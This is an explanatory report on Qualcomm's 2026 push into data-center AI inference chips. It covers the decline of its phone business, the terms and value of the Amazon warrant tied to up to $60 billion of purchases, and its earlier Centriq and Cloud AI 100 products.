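# Qualcomm's move into data-center AI chips and its 2026 agreement with Amazon

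## Why does a smartphone-chip company want to supply data centers?

Qualcomm is an American semiconductor company whose Snapdragon processors run many of the world's Android phones, and phones still bring in most of its chip revenue. In 2026 it made a concerted push to sell to data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI models run. On 8 September Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would work with Amazon on several generations of data-center products. Qualcomm wants this business largely because its phone business is shrinking, mostly for reasons outside its control, and its other lines, though growing fast, are too small to make up the difference.

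Qualcomm earns money in two ways, the larger of which is designing and selling chips. Foundries, such as TSMC of Taiwan, are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and they manufacture Qualcomm's. At the company's Investor Day in New York on 24 June, chief executive Cristiano Amon said Qualcomm finishes more than 75 chip designs a year, uses about 2.5 million wafers (the discs of silicon from which chips are cut) and ships 40 billion components (Qualcomm, 2026).

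Qualcomm's smaller business is licensing. The company did much of the early engineering behind mobile networks and holds patents on it, so phone makers pay it a royalty on their handsets even when another company makes the chips. The royalty depends on the price of the phone, up to a cap. Licensing is very profitable. For the June quarter of 2026, Qualcomm (2026) reported a pre-tax margin of 69% on $1.28 billion of licensing revenue, against 26% on $8.5 billion of chip revenue. But licensing income depends on how many phones the world buys, and it was flat at about $5.6 billion over the year to September 2026, so Qualcomm has to rely on chips if it is to grow.

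Qualcomm's announcements are easy to misread because its fiscal year runs ahead of the calendar year. The fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of September, according to Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. Fiscal 2026 therefore closed on 27 September 2026, and the first quarter of fiscal 2027 is the last quarter of calendar 2026.

### What a data center buys

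Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, using a huge body of text or other data, until its outputs are good. This can take weeks or months of computation. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, as when someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe. A developer pays a large sum to train each new model, but the cost of inference grows with every question anyone asks.

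Qualcomm is targeting inference. Tony Pialis, who runs its data-center division, said at Investor Day that one request to an AI agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task for a user, generates fifty to a hundred times as many inference requests. Qualcomm has a commercial interest in a high estimate, but an increase is plausible because an agent planning a conference has to call the model repeatedly, while a chatbot might answer once.

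An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models faster, or with less energy, than a general-purpose processor, but it is of little use for other work. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that run data centers on the largest scale.

A hyperscaler can buy a merchant chip, which the seller designs and offers to any buyer, or order custom silicon, which is designed for one customer to that customer's specification. Snapdragon is a merchant chip, and competing phone makers buy the same part. In custom work, Pialis explained, Qualcomm helps turn the customer's specification into a chip, sometimes by writing the logic from the start and sometimes by reworking a design the customer already has. Qualcomm then sees the chip through production. The customer gets a chip its competitors cannot buy, while the supplier gets a potentially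 very large order but usually has no other buyer for the chip.

### The phone business in fiscal 2026

Qualcomm's revenue fell 3% in fiscal 2026, to $43.1 billion, according to 凤凰网's *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report of the results that the company released on 4 November. Press accounts of those results seem to contradict one another, mainly because Qualcomm reports its figures both under standard accounting rules and with its own adjustments. Revenue in the September quarter fell 8% under the standard rules and 7% on the adjusted measure. The difference is much larger for profit. Net income for the year rose 146% under the standard rules, helped by a $5.7 billion tax benefit, but fell 15% on the adjusted measure, which is the better guide to how the business did.

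Qualcomm's revenue from handset chips fell 13% in fiscal 2026, to $24.1 billion. It was still growing in the December quarter, when it rose 3% from a year earlier to $7.8 billion (Qualcomm, 2026). By the September quarter it had dropped to $5.14 billion, 26% below the $6.96 billion reported for the same quarter of 2025 (TelecomLead, *Qualcomm Reports $44.3 bn Revenue in Fiscal 2025*).

| Quarter ending | Handsets ($ million) | Automotive ($ million) | IoT ($ million) |
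|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7,824 | 1,101 | 1,688 |
| March 2026 | 6,025 | 1,325 | 1,726 |
| June 2026 | 5,086 | 1,588 | 1,830 |
| September 2026 | 5,137 | 1,990 | 1,888 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 24,072 | 6,004 | 7,132 |

The March row and the December figure for IoT were calculated by subtraction from the totals. IoT, the "internet of things", is Qualcomm's label for a group that includes PCs, smart glasses, networking gear and industrial equipment. Handsets fell from 74% of chip revenue at the start of the year to 57% at the end, more because handset revenue fell than because other revenue rose.

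Part of the fall comes from the price of memory chips, which every phone needs and which demand from data centers has made scarce and very expensive. Some of Qualcomm's large customers cut planned production and ran down their inventories, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026), which cites the annual filing. Others kept building expensive phones but chose a cheaper or older Qualcomm processor to offset the cost of memory, as chief financial officer Akash Palkhiwala told analysts on 29 July (LSEG, *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). Asked about the phone market in 2027, Palkhiwala put its decline at a low-teens percentage and the decline in Qualcomm's Android revenue at 20%, at a cost of more than $1.50 a share. Adjusted earnings for fiscal 2026 were $10.54 a share.

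Palkhiwala expects the Android business to return to its former size once memory prices settle. Qualcomm does not expect the same of its Apple business. For years it supplied the iPhone's modem, the chip that connects a phone to the mobile network. Apple now uses its own modem in some phones, and Qualcomm expects it to rely primarily on in-house modems from here on.

Qualcomm had planned for a gradual exit, assuming that its modems would go into 20% of the iPhones due in autumn 2026 and that Apple products would still bring in a little over $2 billion in fiscal 2027. On the July call, Palkhiwala lowered both estimates, saying that the share would be "materially lower" than 20% and that the revenue would fall below the earlier guidance. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that Apple was worth about $7.5 billion to Qualcomm in fiscal 2026, and Palkhiwala called that fair. On these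 numbers, Qualcomm's yearly revenue from Apple will fall by more than $5 billion between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027. Qualcomm keeps the royalties because Apple has renewed its long-term patent license, as 凤凰网 also reported.

Amon told Reuters that supply constraints explained the speed of Qualcomm's exit from its Apple business, according to Mendes (2026), in *Qualcomm says supply constraints are shrinking its Apple business*. Rasgon asked on the call whether Qualcomm was in effect withholding supply from Apple to use the silicon elsewhere. Palkhiwala did not accept that description and said that supply was one factor and negotiation had settled the rest. Still, a company short of wafers has an obvious reason to favor the customers it expects to keep.

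### Cars came first

Qualcomm started looking beyond phones well before its current data-center plan, though its earlier attempts at server chips were a minor part of that effort. It introduced its first computing chips for cars about ten years ago. When Amon became chief executive in June 2021, the company drew up a strategy to take its phone technology into cars, PCs, headsets and factories. The results were visible by fiscal 2025, when Qualcomm (2025) reported 27% growth in combined automotive and IoT revenue. In fiscal 2026, automotive revenue rose 52%. It reached $1.99 billion in the September quarter, a yearly rate of nearly $8 billion; in July the company had expected about $7 billion.

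In November 2024 Qualcomm told investors that it would earn $22 billion a year outside handsets by fiscal 2029, all of it from cars and IoT. It raised the target to $40 billion in June 2026, and data centers account for most of the increase.

Qualcomm wants to supply data centers because cars and IoT cannot replace its lost handset revenue in time. Those two businesses together added about $2.6 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026, while handsets lost about $3.6 billion. The Apple revenue Qualcomm is due to lose in fiscal 2027 is at least twice what they added. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Qualcomm bets on AI and automotive growth to offset Apple decline* that the company has nevertheless promised to replace that revenue within the year through growth outside handsets. The promise depends on growth of more than 60%, or roughly $7.9 billion of new revenue on a base of $13.1 billion. Qualcomm's data-center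 target for that year is $5 billion. Without data-center revenue, cars and IoT would have to grow more than twice as fast as they did in fiscal 2026.

The move could also be a hedge. Spending on AI data centers has driven up memory prices and held down phone sales. A company that supplies both markets would recover from data centers some of what it loses in phones.

### Low power, and a late start

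Qualcomm bases its claim to be qualified for data centers on its experience with phones. A phone has a small battery and usually no fan, so its chips must do a lot of work on a few watts. Data-center operators are limited by how much electricity they can get. If the supply to a building is fixed, the operator can sell more answers only by using less energy on each. Qualcomm built the launch of Dragonfly, its new data-center brand, around this idea. Mark Zuckerberg endorsed it in a recorded message at the Qualcomm event, crediting the company with decades of work on getting performance out of every watt. He spoke as a customer, since his company, Meta, had just agreed to buy Qualcomm processors.

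Amon also pointed to chip design. Phone chips have long divided their work among specialized circuits, such as one for graphics and another for the camera, and data centers are starting to split AI work between different chips in a similar way. Qualcomm's manufacturing advantage seems harder for imitators to copy than its design experience.

Phone makers need millions of equally fast chips at launch because they don't sell slower and faster versions of the same flagship. Qualcomm therefore has to design its chips to a narrow specification from the start, whereas Intel, in Amon's comparison, can sort its processors by speed and sell the slower ones for less. Amon said Qualcomm can take a new manufacturing process to 100,000 wafers within about two quarters. Hyperscalers that have struggled with faulty parts may well value a supplier that can quickly produce consistent chips in large volumes.

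It is less clear how far Qualcomm's skill at saving power carries over to data centers. A phone chip draws a few watts, while the AI systems that Pialis described draw hundreds of kilowatts. Pialis says the worst bottleneck in those systems is memory, with processors spending much of their energy moving data back and forth. A more power-efficient processor does not solve that problem, and Qualcomm has a separate design meant to address it. The data-center business draws on phone engineering, but a good part of it came through acquisitions. In February Qualcomm (2026) announced that it had completed the purchase of Alphawave Semi, whose products connect chips to one another. Pialis joined Qualcomm through that purchase. In July Qualcomm closed the purchase of Modular, which makes AI software.

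Qualcomm may be too late. Nvidia's accelerators are the standard choice, and the hyperscalers have been developing their own chips. Amon raised the question himself at the Investor Day and answered, "It is never too late for Qualcomm." He argued that the market moves so fast that a company with better technology can always find room. That argument would apply to any market where a company had better technology, and Qualcomm's first accelerator of the new design was still a year from launch.

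Later in the afternoon, Amon argued more convincingly that Nvidia's hold on inference is weaker than its hold on training. As evidence that Nvidia is not the only option for inference, he cited the wide use of Google's accelerators and Nvidia's own deal for Groq, which makes inference chips with a different design. This suggests that Qualcomm could win inference business, though other chipmakers could too.

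Pialis pointed to Qualcomm's record of entering markets and eventually leading them. Cars are the best example, but the automotive business took about ten years to reach $6 billion in annual revenue, and Qualcomm plans to make nearly as much from data centers in fiscal 2027 alone. On the July call, Amon acknowledged that investors wanted more proof that a new entrant could deliver, and said many prospective customers were waiting to see working chips before deciding.

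## What did Qualcomm and Amazon agree, and how firm is the $60 billion?

Qualcomm reached its deal with Amazon six weeks after the July call. Amazon made an initial purchase commitment, whose size neither company has announced, but it did not commit to spend $60 billion. That figure comes from a warrant, which gives Amazon the right to buy new Qualcomm shares at a fixed price. Amazon would have to pay Qualcomm $60 billion to earn the right to buy all of them.

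### The announcement

Qualcomm (2026) said in its press release of 8 September it would work with Amazon on customized silicon for AI inference over multiple generations. The chips are for the data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The wording leaves open whether Qualcomm will design a whole accelerator for Amazon, adapt one of its own or supply only some of the circuits for a chip that Amazon designs.

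The companies are also working on optical links, which carry data between machines as light in glass fiber. Qualcomm will supply its SerDes, the circuits that turn parallel data inside a chip into a fast serial stream and back. It will also supply its optical DSPs, the chips that encode data for the fiber and correct distortion. The planned links run at up to 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) per second, with faster generations to follow.

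Qualcomm is the customer in the remaining part of the deal. It plans to run more of its chip-design software on AWS and to use Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives companies access to AI models. Qualcomm hopes this will speed up chip design, but it gave no target and did not say how much it would spend.

Qualcomm did not name any Amazon chip or give volumes, prices or delivery dates. It also did not say how many generations the deal covers or whether Amazon would buy finished accelerators. Prasad Kalyanaraman, a vice president at AWS, confirmed in the release that the two companies were working on customized silicon and connectivity, but added no detail. The release does not mention the warrant or the $60 billion, which Qualcomm disclosed the same day in a filing with the US securities regulator.

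### The terms of the warrant

Qualcomm issued the warrant on 3 September to an Amazon affiliate called Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings, according to Inversor Latam's *Qualcomm emitió un warrant a Amazon* (2026). The affiliate may buy up to 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each until 3 September 2036, but it does not have to buy any. The warrant carries no voting or other shareholder rights, according to 钛媒体's *高通将向亚马逊发行至多2500万股股票的认股权证*, a Chinese summary of the filing.

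Amazon can buy shares under the warrant only once they vest. When Qualcomm issued the warrant, 3.75 million shares, or 15% of the total, vested in return for Amazon's initial purchase commitment. Vesting only means that Amazon may now buy these shares, though 信報財經新聞's *高通向亞馬遜發認股權證 獲採購多達600億美元晶片* reported that it had already exercised its right to them.

The other 21.25 million shares vest only with certain commercial arrangements, purchase orders and actual purchases by Amazon, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that represented Qualcomm on the warrant. 钛媒体 adds that the purchase orders must be binding and that the payments counted toward vesting are capped at $60 billion. None of these accounts gives the number of shares tied to each condition.

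Amazon's payments for Qualcomm's server chips, technology, systems and manufacturing services all count toward the $60 billion. The manufacturing payments could be large. If Qualcomm arranged for a foundry to make a chip that Amazon had designed, much of Amazon's payment would go to the foundry, but presumably all of it would count. The list does not name optical parts, though "technology" and "systems" are broad enough to include them.

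### Why $60 billion is a ceiling

The $60 billion is the amount of Qualcomm products Amazon would have to buy to earn all the shares, and Amazon could stop well short of it. If it stopped at $5 billion, the shares it had not yet earned would never vest, and buying more than $60 billion would earn it no extra shares. Reuters' *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon* (2026) correctly reported that Amazon "could buy up to" $60 billion. KSL's *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with Amazon* said the shares were "in exchange for $60 billion in business", which makes the purchases sound settled.

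Amazon had probably not yet signed the later agreements or placed most of the orders when the warrant was signed. Signing commercial arrangements and placing binding orders both cause shares to vest, but on 3 September only the shares for the initial commitment had vested.

The shares that vested with Amazon's initial commitment are not a reliable guide to its size. 15% of the shares vested at once, which would imply a commitment of $9 billion, or 15% of $60 billion, if shares vested in proportion to purchases. But the two companies could have attached any number of shares to the first order. A supplier trying to win its first big customer in a new market has good reason to be generous at the start, so the commitment could be far below $9 billion.

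The $60 billion ceiling is still weak evidence of how much the companies expect Amazon to spend. If Amazon expected to spend only $2 billion, it would have had little reason to accept a schedule running to $60 billion, because most of its shares would be out of reach. But a high ceiling has no downside for Qualcomm, since it makes each share harder for Amazon to earn and produces an impressive headline. The payments may also be spread over as long as ten years, which would average $6 billion a year if Amazon reached the ceiling at the end of that period.

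### What the warrant is worth

Amazon would pay $4.03 billion to use the whole warrant, which covers 25 million shares at $161.26 each. Many reports gave this sum, rounded to $4 billion, as the warrant's value. OODA Loop's *Qualcomm issues Amazon warrants to acquire $4 billion worth of chipmaker's stock* called the warrant "a total investment of $4 billion", and The Next Web's *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS* (2026) called it "a $4B position". Amazon has not invested that money and may never do so. If Qualcomm's shares traded at $180, the right to buy them at $161.26 would be worth about $19 a share.

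When Amazon uses the warrant, its gain on each share is the share price minus the $161.26 exercise price. At a share price of $180, Amazon gains $18.74 a share, or about $469 million on all 25 million shares. Amazon must pay Qualcomm $60 billion before it earns all the shares, so this gain is equivalent to a 0.8% discount. At $300 a share, the gain is $3.47 billion, a 5.8% discount. Each $24 rise in the share price above $161.26 adds one percentage point to the discount.

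| Qualcomm share price | Amazon's gain on 25 million shares | Gain as a share of $60 billion | New shares issued in a cashless exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $161.26 or less | None | 0% | None |
| $180 | $469 million | 0.8% | 2.6 million |
| $240 | $1.97 billion | 3.3% | 8.2 million |
| $300 | $3.47 billion | 5.8% | 11.6 million |

The last column assumes that Amazon chooses a cashless exercise, which the warrant allows. Amazon would then pay nothing and receive only shares equal in value to its gain. At $180 a share, the gain would be $469 million, or 2.6 million shares. If Amazon paid cash instead, Qualcomm would issue all 25 million shares and receive $4.03 billion. It could use that money to buy back about 22.4 million shares at the same price, so the net increase would still be 2.6 million shares.

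Neither case would heavily dilute existing shareholders. Qualcomm had 1,070 million shares outstanding on 2 November 2026. A full exercise for cash would increase that number by about 2.3%, and a cashless exercise at $300 would increase it by about 1.1%.

The table understates what the warrant is worth today, because Amazon has ten years to wait for a higher share price and loses nothing if the price falls. Black–Scholes, the best-known option-pricing formula, values the full warrant at $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, or around 3% of $60 billion. This assumes a share price of $169 (roughly where Qualcomm traded just before the announcement), annual volatility of 30% to 40%, an interest rate of 4% and a dividend yield of 2%. It also assumes that every share vests, so the warrant is worth less if Amazon might not buy enough to earn them all.

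### How the discount reaches the accounts

Qualcomm is in effect giving Amazon a discount paid in shares, and US accounting rules treat such a warrant much like a discount. A company that gives a customer shares or warrants without getting a separate product or service in return subtracts their value from the revenue it reports on sales to that customer. It generally measures that value at the grant date and, if the warrant counts as equity, does not change it later just because its share price has moved.

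If Qualcomm valued the warrant at $70 a share, or $1.75 billion in all, and expected Amazon to spend the full $60 billion, the warrant would amount to a 2.9% discount. Qualcomm would then report about $971 million of revenue for every $1 billion Amazon paid for chips. If the shares later rose to $300, Amazon's gain would be worth 5.8% of its purchases, but Qualcomm would still deduct only 2.9% from revenue, which would understate the discount's cost to its shareholders.

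The deduction can be much larger relative to revenue at a small company. Plug Power, an American maker of hydrogen fuel cells, gave Amazon a warrant in 2017. At the end of 2020, Plug waived the last vesting conditions, and the resulting charge helped push its reported revenue for the year below zero. Qualcomm doesn't face that risk because its revenue is far larger than any plausible value of its own warrant.

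Qualcomm's headline results for the September quarter do not show the warrant's cost. EconoTimes reported revenue of $10.322 billion under standard accounting rules, while ケータイ Watch's *クアルコム、2026年度第4四半期および通期決算を発表* (2026) reported $10.442 billion on the company's adjusted measure. Those totals alone do not explain the $120 million difference or show that the warrant caused it.

### Other warrants for customers

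Amazon has obtained warrants from suppliers for years, and the Qualcomm terms look much like earlier ones. In March 2025 Applied Optoelectronics, a small American maker of optical modules, gave Amazon a ten-year warrant on about 7.9 million shares at roughly $23.70 each. One-sixth of those shares vested immediately, and the rest depended on payments of up to $4 billion. The Qualcomm warrant also lasts ten years, with a similar share vested at the start and the same kind of payment ceiling. Its structure therefore probably reflects Amazon's usual practice more than anything particular to Qualcomm.

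AMD, Nvidia's main rival in selling AI accelerators, offered OpenAI far more than Qualcomm offered Amazon. In October 2025 it granted OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. The shares vest as OpenAI installs up to six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators and as AMD's share price passes set targets, the highest of which is $600. At one cent a share, OpenAI would receive nearly the full value of the stock, or about $96 billion if all the shares vested and AMD traded at $600. Amazon gets only the rise in Qualcomm's share price above $161.26, on a stake of about 2.3%.

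### Is the deal circular?

Reuters described the Amazon agreement as an example of "intertwined financing in the AI boom". The worry is that chipmakers are paying their own customers to buy from them. Investors bid up the supplier's shares because of the customer's order, and if the supplier paid in shares or warrants, that payment becomes worth more. Outsiders then struggle to tell how much of the demand would exist without the payment.

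Qualcomm's shares rose by as much as 8.7% on the day of the announcement, to $183.49, and were later up 3.5% at $174.56, according to 信報財經新聞. At the lower price, Qualcomm was worth about $6 billion more than before the announcement, and Amazon's potential gain on the warrant had grown by nearly $150 million. Amazon already had a potential gain before the announcement because the shares were trading about $7 above the exercise price. Qualcomm also plans to spend more on AWS, so some money will flow back to Amazon, though probably very little compared with $60 billion.

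The warrant is far too small an incentive to make it worth Amazon buying chips it does not need. Even at $300 a share, Amazon would get back less than six cents for each dollar it spent. This is a better defense of the warrant than the usual one, that the shares vest only when the customer buys something. Vesting does mostly depend on purchases here, but the first 3.75 million shares vested against a commitment, before Amazon had to complete the purchases, and signing further arrangements can also count. Qualcomm is also not lending Amazon the money for its purchases, as some telecom-equipment makers did for their customers during the dot-com boom, and Amazon would pay Qualcomm if it exercised the warrant for cash.

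The charge of circularity is therefore fairly weak. The discount might still have influenced Amazon's choice of supplier, but that is an ordinary reason to offer one. Investors are more likely to make the mistake of treating the ceiling as orders already placed. If Qualcomm discloses in later filings how many of the remaining 21.25 million shares have vested, investors can roughly track Amazon's progress, though some of those shares may vest on signatures and orders before Amazon has paid for any chips.

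## What had Qualcomm sold to data centers before?

Since 2023, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has rented out machines containing an earlier Qualcomm AI accelerator, the Cloud AI 100, though probably not many of them. Before that, Qualcomm sold a general-purpose server processor, the Centriq 2400, but began to retreat from it within six months of its launch. Both chips were energy-efficient, which is also Qualcomm's main argument for its new products, but that was not enough to build a large business.

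### The Centriq server processor

A server's central processor runs its operating system, databases and most other ordinary software. In 2017, Intel made almost all of these processors. In Qualcomm's *Q&A* (2017), an interview on the company's blog, server chief Anand Chandrasekher valued the data-center chip market at $15 billion to $16 billion and expected it to reach $20 billion by 2020.

Qualcomm announced its plan to enter this market in November 2014 and demonstrated a 48-core chip in December 2016, according to a timeline by the hardware-review site AnandTech. Each core runs its own stream of instructions. Qualcomm launched the Centriq 2400 in November 2017. Samsung manufactured the chip, which had up to 48 cores and drew less than 120 watts.

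The cores used the instruction set of Arm, a British company whose technology is in nearly every phone. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Intel's processors use a different one, x86, so a program built for an Intel server will not run on an Arm chip until someone rebuilds and tests it. Every Centriq buyer would have had to do some of this work or wait for its software suppliers to do it.

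Qualcomm tried to make the switch worthwhile with a low price. The 48-core model cost $1,995 and a 40-core version cost $888, while Intel charged $10,009 for the Xeon Platinum 8180, the chip Qualcomm chose for comparison, according to Techgage. Qualcomm (2017) claimed more than four times the Intel chip's performance per dollar and up to 45% more performance per watt. Since the Centriq cost a fifth as much, it needed only about 80% of the Intel chip's performance to meet the first claim. The comparison also used list prices, which the largest cloud companies rarely pay.

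Twenty-seven companies took part in the launch, including Microsoft, Alibaba, LinkedIn and Uber. Many of the others made software or components and were there to show that their products worked with the chip. Google sent a statement welcoming more choice in server processors, though a large Intel customer had reason to welcome a competitor whether or not it planned to buy from one. Hewlett Packard Enterprise came closest to a commitment, saying it would ship Centriq servers to early customers at the start of 2018. Qualcomm announced no orders of a stated size.

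By then Broadcom, a rival chipmaker, was trying to buy Qualcomm against its management's wishes. To persuade shareholders to reject the offer, Qualcomm promised to cut its annual costs by $1 billion. Broadcom dropped the bid in March 2018 after President Trump blocked it on national-security grounds, but Qualcomm still began cutting jobs in April, Reuters reported in *Qualcomm begins layoffs as part of cost cuts* (2018). Vanian (2018), in *Qualcomm Shares Tank Amid Layoffs*, put the number of job cuts at around 1,500 in California.

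The server business was an obvious candidate for savings because it had cost a great deal and earned very little. Waters (2018) reported Chandrasekher's departure in May and wrote that Steve Mollenkopf, then chief executive, had told analysts that Qualcomm was concentrating on cuts outside its core products. That month, Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Is Said to Plan Exit From Server Chips Amid Cost Cuts* (2018) reported that the company was considering closing or selling the unit. Qualcomm had neither confirmed nor denied this two months later, according to Cutress (2018) in *Qualcomm's Server Team Loses VP of Technology, Centriq Future Unknown*.

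Qualcomm finally acknowledged that it was reducing its data-center investment when it laid off another 269 people, according to CRN's *Qualcomm Confirms 269 Layoffs As Data Center Ambitions Fade*. It said it would keep supporting HXT, its server-chip joint venture in China, and pursuing AI inference in the cloud.

Centriq was not on the market long enough to show whether customers would buy it. Qualcomm had spent more than four years developing the chip and sold it for about six months before the reports of an exit. The Next Platform, a site that covers data-center hardware, called competing with Intel "a long game", because a new supplier has to pay for several generations of chips while it wins over software makers and server builders.

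Qualcomm's bet on Arm servers turned out to be sound. Amazon introduced its own Arm server processor, Graviton, in November 2018 and has since built several generations of it. Unlike Qualcomm, Amazon could put the chips in its own data centers and didn't have to find a first customer.

### The Cloud AI 100

The inference product that Qualcomm kept after the cuts was the Cloud AI 100, an accelerator card it announced in 2019. *Amazon EC2 DL2q instance for cost-efficient, high-performance AI inference*, a post by Roy, a Qualcomm product director, gives the specifications of an AWS machine with eight of the cards. They work out to 14 AI cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and about 350 trillion 8-bit operations a second per card.

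Each chip also holds 126 megabytes of SRAM, a fast but bulky memory built into the processor. That is large for on-chip memory, and a small AI model can fit inside it. ResNet-50, a widely used model for recognizing what is in a photograph, needs only about 25 megabytes if each of its internal numbers takes one byte. The chip can load it once and then process one picture after another.

This design did well in MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies run the same AI models on their own hardware. In the round published in April 2023, the Cloud AI 100 handled more image classification and object detection queries per watt than the H100, Nvidia's leading accelerator at the time. Nvidia was ahead on language processing.

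The card is less suited to large language models because they don't fit in its SRAM. These models write their answers one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's numbers from memory. The Cloud AI 100 uses ordinary DDR memory, which it can read at about 136 gigabytes a second. Reading a model that filled the card's 16 gigabytes would take almost 0.12 seconds, so a single user could get at most 8.5 tokens a second.

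Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked beside the processor. The A100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes a second from this memory, nearly twice the combined rate of the eight Qualcomm cards in the AWS machine. Qualcomm's remedies were to store the model's numbers in a compressed format and to serve many users at once, so that each reading of the model produces a token for all of them. Both remedies help, but they also help on GPUs, the type of accelerator Nvidia sells.

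### Amazon's first Qualcomm accelerators

On 15 November 2023, AWS began renting out machines with eight Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 cards each, under the name DL2q (AWS, 2023). These were the first machines to offer Qualcomm's AI technology in a public cloud. AWS offered them in one size and in two regions, Oregon and Frankfurt.

AWS suggested two uses for the DL2q instances. The first was ordinary inference, such as summarizing text or running a virtual assistant. The second was testing AI software that would later run on Qualcomm chips in phones or cars. Because those chips use related technology, an engineer could test a driver-assistance model in the cloud and expect it to behave similarly in the vehicle. BMW was to be the first carmaker to use DL2q this way, for the automated-driving features of its Neue Klasse cars, according to AWS's *OEMs accelerate automated feature development with new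 Amazon EC2 DL2q instances*. Being able to test on related hardware in the cloud gave Qualcomm an advantage over Nvidia, but only among companies already building products around Qualcomm chips.

AWS still listed DL2q among its current products in August 2026, in *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types*, and had updated the machines' software in June. An hour costs $8.92, or $3.57 with a three-year commitment, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 DL2q Instances*. On that page, AWS promotes the machines with the cost of running ResNet-50 and BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards.

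AWS has not published usage figures for DL2q, but it appears to be a small product. In April 2026 the machines were still available in only two regions, according to CloudPrice's *dl2q.24xlarge*. AWS also never added a version with Qualcomm's later and much larger card, though it introduced several generations of Nvidia machines and a new generation of its own Trainium accelerator over the same period. AWS still sells DL2q, but this is weak evidence of demand because installed machines cost little to keep offering.

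The episode gave Amazon's engineers direct experience with Qualcomm's hardware and software well before the 2026 deal. It also shows that launching a product with Amazon does not always lead to large orders.

### How the Ultra card compared with GPUs

Qualcomm addressed the memory shortage with the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, which puts four chips on one card, with a total of 64 cores and 576 megabytes of SRAM. The card has 128 gigabytes of memory, eight times as much as the card used in DL2q, and Qualcomm rates its power draw at 150 watts.

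In *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (2025), Sada, Tatineni and colleagues tested the Ultra at the University of California, San Diego, on 15 openly available models. The models had between 117 million and 90 billion parameters, the internal numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers sent each model a fixed prompt, with 32 to 256 requests running at once, and recorded how many tokens it produced and how much power the accelerators drew. For each model, they compared Qualcomm's efficiency with that of the GPU setup that ran it fastest.

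The Ultra produced more tokens per unit of energy on 12 of the 15 models. A single card was faster than the best GPU setup on nine models and slower on the other six, all of which had more than 20 billion parameters. The table gives seven of the results, with efficiency in tokens per joule (one joule is one watt for one second).

| Model | Fastest GPU | Tokens per joule, GPU | Tokens per joule, Ultra | Tokens per second, GPU | Tokens per second, one Ultra card |
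|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | A100 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 4,338 | 5,063 |
| StarCoder2 15B | H200 | 10.6 | 27.8 | 3,990 | 6,260 |
| Gemma 2 27B | H200 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 4,100 | 5,638 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | A100 | 14.0 | 16.9 | 6,215 | 4,927 |
| DeepSeek 70B | H200 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 4,333 | 3,285 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | H200 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 5,366 | 4,528 |
| Llama 90B Vision | H200 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3,556 | 3,481 |

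The efficiency and speed columns come from separate runs. To measure efficiency, the researchers used from half a card for the small models to one and a half cards for the largest.

These results are encouraging for Qualcomm, but there are several reasons to discount them. The newest Nvidia chip tested seems to have run well below its potential. On Llama 3.1 8B it was slower than the older A100, despite having memory more than twice as fast. The paper calls the chip an H200 but describes a GH200, which joins the same kind of GPU to an Arm processor, and the researchers warn that their serving software had trouble with that combination.

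The speeds on small models look odd too. The A100 produced about 4,100 tokens a second on the smallest model and 4,300 on one nearly 70 times larger. A much smaller model should run much faster, so something other than the GPU, such as the software that handled the requests, was probably limiting the speed. In that case, the Ultra's big lead on small models mostly reflects how little power it draws while idle.

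Choosing the fastest GPU setup for comparison also made Qualcomm's chip look better in one case. On a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the Ultra was more than six times as efficient as eight Nvidia A6000 workstation cards, which together drew 1,242 watts. A single A100 ran the same model at 83% of the eight cards' speed. If that A100 drew as much power as the A100s did on other models, the Ultra would be only 1.6 to 2.7 times as efficient as the A100.

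Other errors may have hurt Qualcomm's results. One of its three efficiency losses came on Granite 20B, where the paper lists two Qualcomm chips drawing 441 watts. Two chips drew about 150 watts on every other model, and 441 watts matches the readings for six chips. Elsewhere, the paper also gives a far higher speed for one card running Granite, so the loss may be a mistake. Even the usual readings imply nearly 300 watts for a full card, about twice Qualcomm's rating, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

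Sada and colleagues thank Qualcomm for hardware access and debugging support, which an ordinary buyer might not get. Their study is decent evidence that the Ultra used less energy than the GPUs of its time on models of up to about 40 billion parameters. The evidence is much weaker for the three models with 70 billion or more, since the Ultra used more energy than the GPUs on two of them. Those larger models are closer to what a hyperscaler needs to run, so Qualcomm has to show that its newer accelerators, starting with the AI200, perform well on models of that size.

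### Nuvia and the dispute with Arm

Qualcomm's return to server processors began in 2021, when it bought Nuvia for $1.4 billion. Former Apple engineers had founded Nuvia two years earlier to design Arm-based server processors. Qualcomm first used their work in other products, most visibly the Snapdragon X laptop chips. It has since returned to servers with a processor called the C1000.

Nuvia held an architecture license from Arm, which allows a company to design its own cores around Arm's instruction set. Most chipmakers buy finished core designs from Arm and pay more for them. Qualcomm continued Nuvia's work under its own architecture license. In internal documents, Qualcomm projected that it would save up to $1.4 billion a year on payments to Arm, according to testimony reported in *Qualcomm wins a legal battle over Arm chip licensing*.

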